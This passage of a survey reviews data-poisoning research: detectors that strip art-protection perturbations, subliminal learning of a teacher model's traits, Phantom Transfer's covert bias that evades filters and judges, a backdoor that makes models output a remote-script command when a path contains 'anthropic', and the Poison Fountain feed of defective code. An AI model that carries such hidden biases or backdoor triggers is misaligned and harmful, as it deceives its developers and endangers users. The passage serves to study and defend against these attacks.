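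According to LightShed's project page, people have downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times. Opponents can also download them, run them on their own pictures and study what changes. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such examples to detect and remove the perturbations. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed suppresses a picture's content and amplifies the regular patterns of the perturbation. It then estimates the perturbation, subtracts it from the picture, and gives a confidence score for whether the picture was protected.

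LightShed detected 99.98% of the images protected with Nightshade and flagged none of the clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that it effectively removed the perturbations and worked against Glaze and other tools. At that detection rate, it could still miss 200 of a million protected images, which might be enough to corrupt a rare concept if they all concerned it.

Before LightShed existed, the developers argued in *Nightshade* that a company that detects and deletes the poisoned pictures is doing what the artist wants, so the tool would act as a "do-not-train" filter. That is a good answer to sample removal, but LightShed also cleans the pictures, so a company could train on them after all.

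They have answered other removal methods more directly. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), they disputed IMPRESS. *GLEAN* (2024) reports that they later released Glaze 2.1 to resist two more methods, and objected that these methods reduced picture quality. GLEAN is itself a purifier, trained on pictures protected with version 2.1, and its inventors describe its results as promising. Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, now offers version 2.2, which adds support for newer graphics cards, but the page has no statement on LightShed.

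### Training data written by another model

Developers often fine-tune one language model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher). Whoever controls the teacher controls every training sample. One hidden instruction to the teacher can influence all its answers, even if none mentions the subject of the instruction.

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

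1. Give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and collect its answers.
3. Fine-tune the student on these questions and answers.
4. Ask the student about subjects related to the trait, such as its favourite animal.

Filtering out references to cats doesn't prevent the effect. The experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) keep only answers made up of three-digit numbers and separators, so a person reading the 10,000 examples in each dataset would see only lists of numbers.

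The strength of the effect varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, while students of a teacher that loved owls named owls in 9%. When the teachers hated these things instead, the figures were 3% and 0%. In 53 of 56 students, training on numbers also moved the internal representations of unrelated images closer to the teacher's trait, even when the teacher hated it.

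Subliminal learning is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. It almost disappeared when a Qwen model learned from data written by GPT-4o. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. If that is right, a developer who fine-tunes all the parameters might avoid the problem.

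Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the trait to a single direction in the teacher's internal activations. When they removed this direction while the teacher was writing its answers, students trained on those answers barely acquired the trait. When they added the direction in place of the instruction, students did acquire the trait. In both cases, they had filtered out data related to the trait. Removing the direction prevents the problem at its source, but it requires access to the teacher's internals.

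Subliminal learning spreads a trait across the whole dataset, but lowering accuracy isn't the goal. The student model can learn the ordinary task and still acquire a preference its developer didn't intend. An attack can therefore affect every sample without being an availability attack. The standard attacks that Yu and Sakuma compare don't include this combination.

### Filtering data written by a biased teacher

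In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to more realistic data. They used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions such as "explain what an API is". The teacher, usually Google's Gemma-3, wrote short answers while following a hidden instruction to favour Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the chosen subject. A second model, GPT-5.1-mini, checked each answer three times for favourable sentiment, and they deleted the answer if it found any. The biased teacher had written every remaining answer, though the dataset looked like one for teaching a model to be concise.

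They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini on these answers and asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on answers from an unbiased teacher almost never named the chosen subject. The table shows how often the poisoned models named it after three treatments of the data. Deleting a random tenth of the answers serves as the control. The judge, another copy of GPT-5.1-mini, was given a full description of the attack and deleted whatever it flagged as suspicious.

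| Student | Subject | Random tenth deleted | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

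The informed judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers. A word-frequency filter flagged 4.3% to 5.4%, even though it could compare them with answers from an unbiased teacher. Simpler versions of the two filters flagged similar shares of clean data, 7.8% for the judge and 3.6% for the word-frequency filter. The same kinds of filter caught every sample of an ordinary backdoor attack with a fixed trigger word, so poor design alone does not explain the low detection rates.

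Spectral signatures failed too, and GPT-4.1 Mini still named the chosen subject between 36% and 78% of the time. Three other detectors that compare internal representations also failed. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison completely removed the preference for Stalin but left the rates for the other three subjects at 34% to 56%. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from their strongest defences as marginal. That seems fair for the judge, but paraphrasing lowered the rate for Reagan on GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%. Paraphrasing keeps every sample and tries to remove the hidden signal, so it is closer to purification than to filtering.

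Unlike subliminal learning, the attack works between different model families, possibly because models learn similar associations between wording and subjects, which would let one model learn from hints in another's style. This would also explain why the attack worked better with open-ended requests, which allow the teacher's answers to vary more. The mechanism may differ from the one Blank and colleagues found, since adding a direction to the teacher's activations did not reproduce the full effect here.

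The attack's effect depends on the proportion of answers that are poisoned. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Mixing in answers from a trusted source should therefore weaken the attack, but deleting a few per cent of a fully poisoned set leaves the remaining answers all poisoned.

Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor version of the attack, with 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean samples. The teacher reworded the questions while favouring Reagan and answered them while favouring Catholicism. The students then favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan. Asking a finished model directly about its preferences revealed something odd in every test of the ordinary attack, and in 30% of tests on an unpoisoned model. Direct questioning worked much less well on the backdoored models.

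### The open web

No single party controls more than a small share of the text and pictures on the web. According to an estimate cited by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker could have bought the expired domains behind 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60, but the other 99.99% would have remained out of reach. Such a small share is a threat mainly because a backdoor needs so little poison. In tests by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough.

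*AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports a newer experiment by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They trained models with up to four billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the text. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary notes on software changes, but they trained the models to respond to any file path containing the word "anthropic" with a command that runs a remote script. The backdoor survived further training on clean data, including reinforcement learning. For 92.7% of the test prompts with the trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. An independent 8% chance on each attempt would be enough to give that result.

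Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, aims to do general damage instead. Its operators provide what they call a practically endless stream of poisoned training data, and website owners hide links to it in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to follow. Its backers say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An unnamed member told *The Register* that the people behind it work for major US AI companies and that the data is code with logic errors and other bugs.

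Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026 and found both prose and code. They checked 322 documents by hand, and 68.0% contained a real defect, such as a misused programming function, broken logic or a false fact. One text reported on a baseball team called the Fort Worth Astros, which doesn't exist.

They also ran the output through the public filters that developers use to prepare training data. The filter for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Of the Poison Fountain code it kept, 65.2% was defective, almost the same share as before filtering. Three well-known prose filters kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose. A rule that requires most words to contain a letter caused most of the deletions, and it removes genuine technical documentation even more often. The filters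 check a document's form, not whether its content is correct. Removing duplicates doesn't help either, because Poison Fountain generates new text for every request.

Getting past a filter matters only if a crawler collects the text. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, adds hidden links to the poisoned pages, but by default it also includes instructions for crawlers not to follow them, so only crawlers that ignore such instructions would collect the poison. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, stored 14 documents from the feed in the first half of 2026. StarCoder2's training data comes from public repositories, so somebody would also have to upload the code there.

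Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Landymore measured Poison Fountain's effect on a trained model, and Landymore reports only the backers' claims about the harm it could do. Poison Fountain is an availability attack with a very low poison ratio, because it has no trigger and its backers want to damage models in general. Zhang and colleagues instead classify it as an attack on integrity and mention how few documents a backdoor needs. Correct code and text elsewhere on the web would probably outweigh its output on most subjects. Harm is more likely with a rarely used programming library, where a few wrong examples could make up much of the training data on it.
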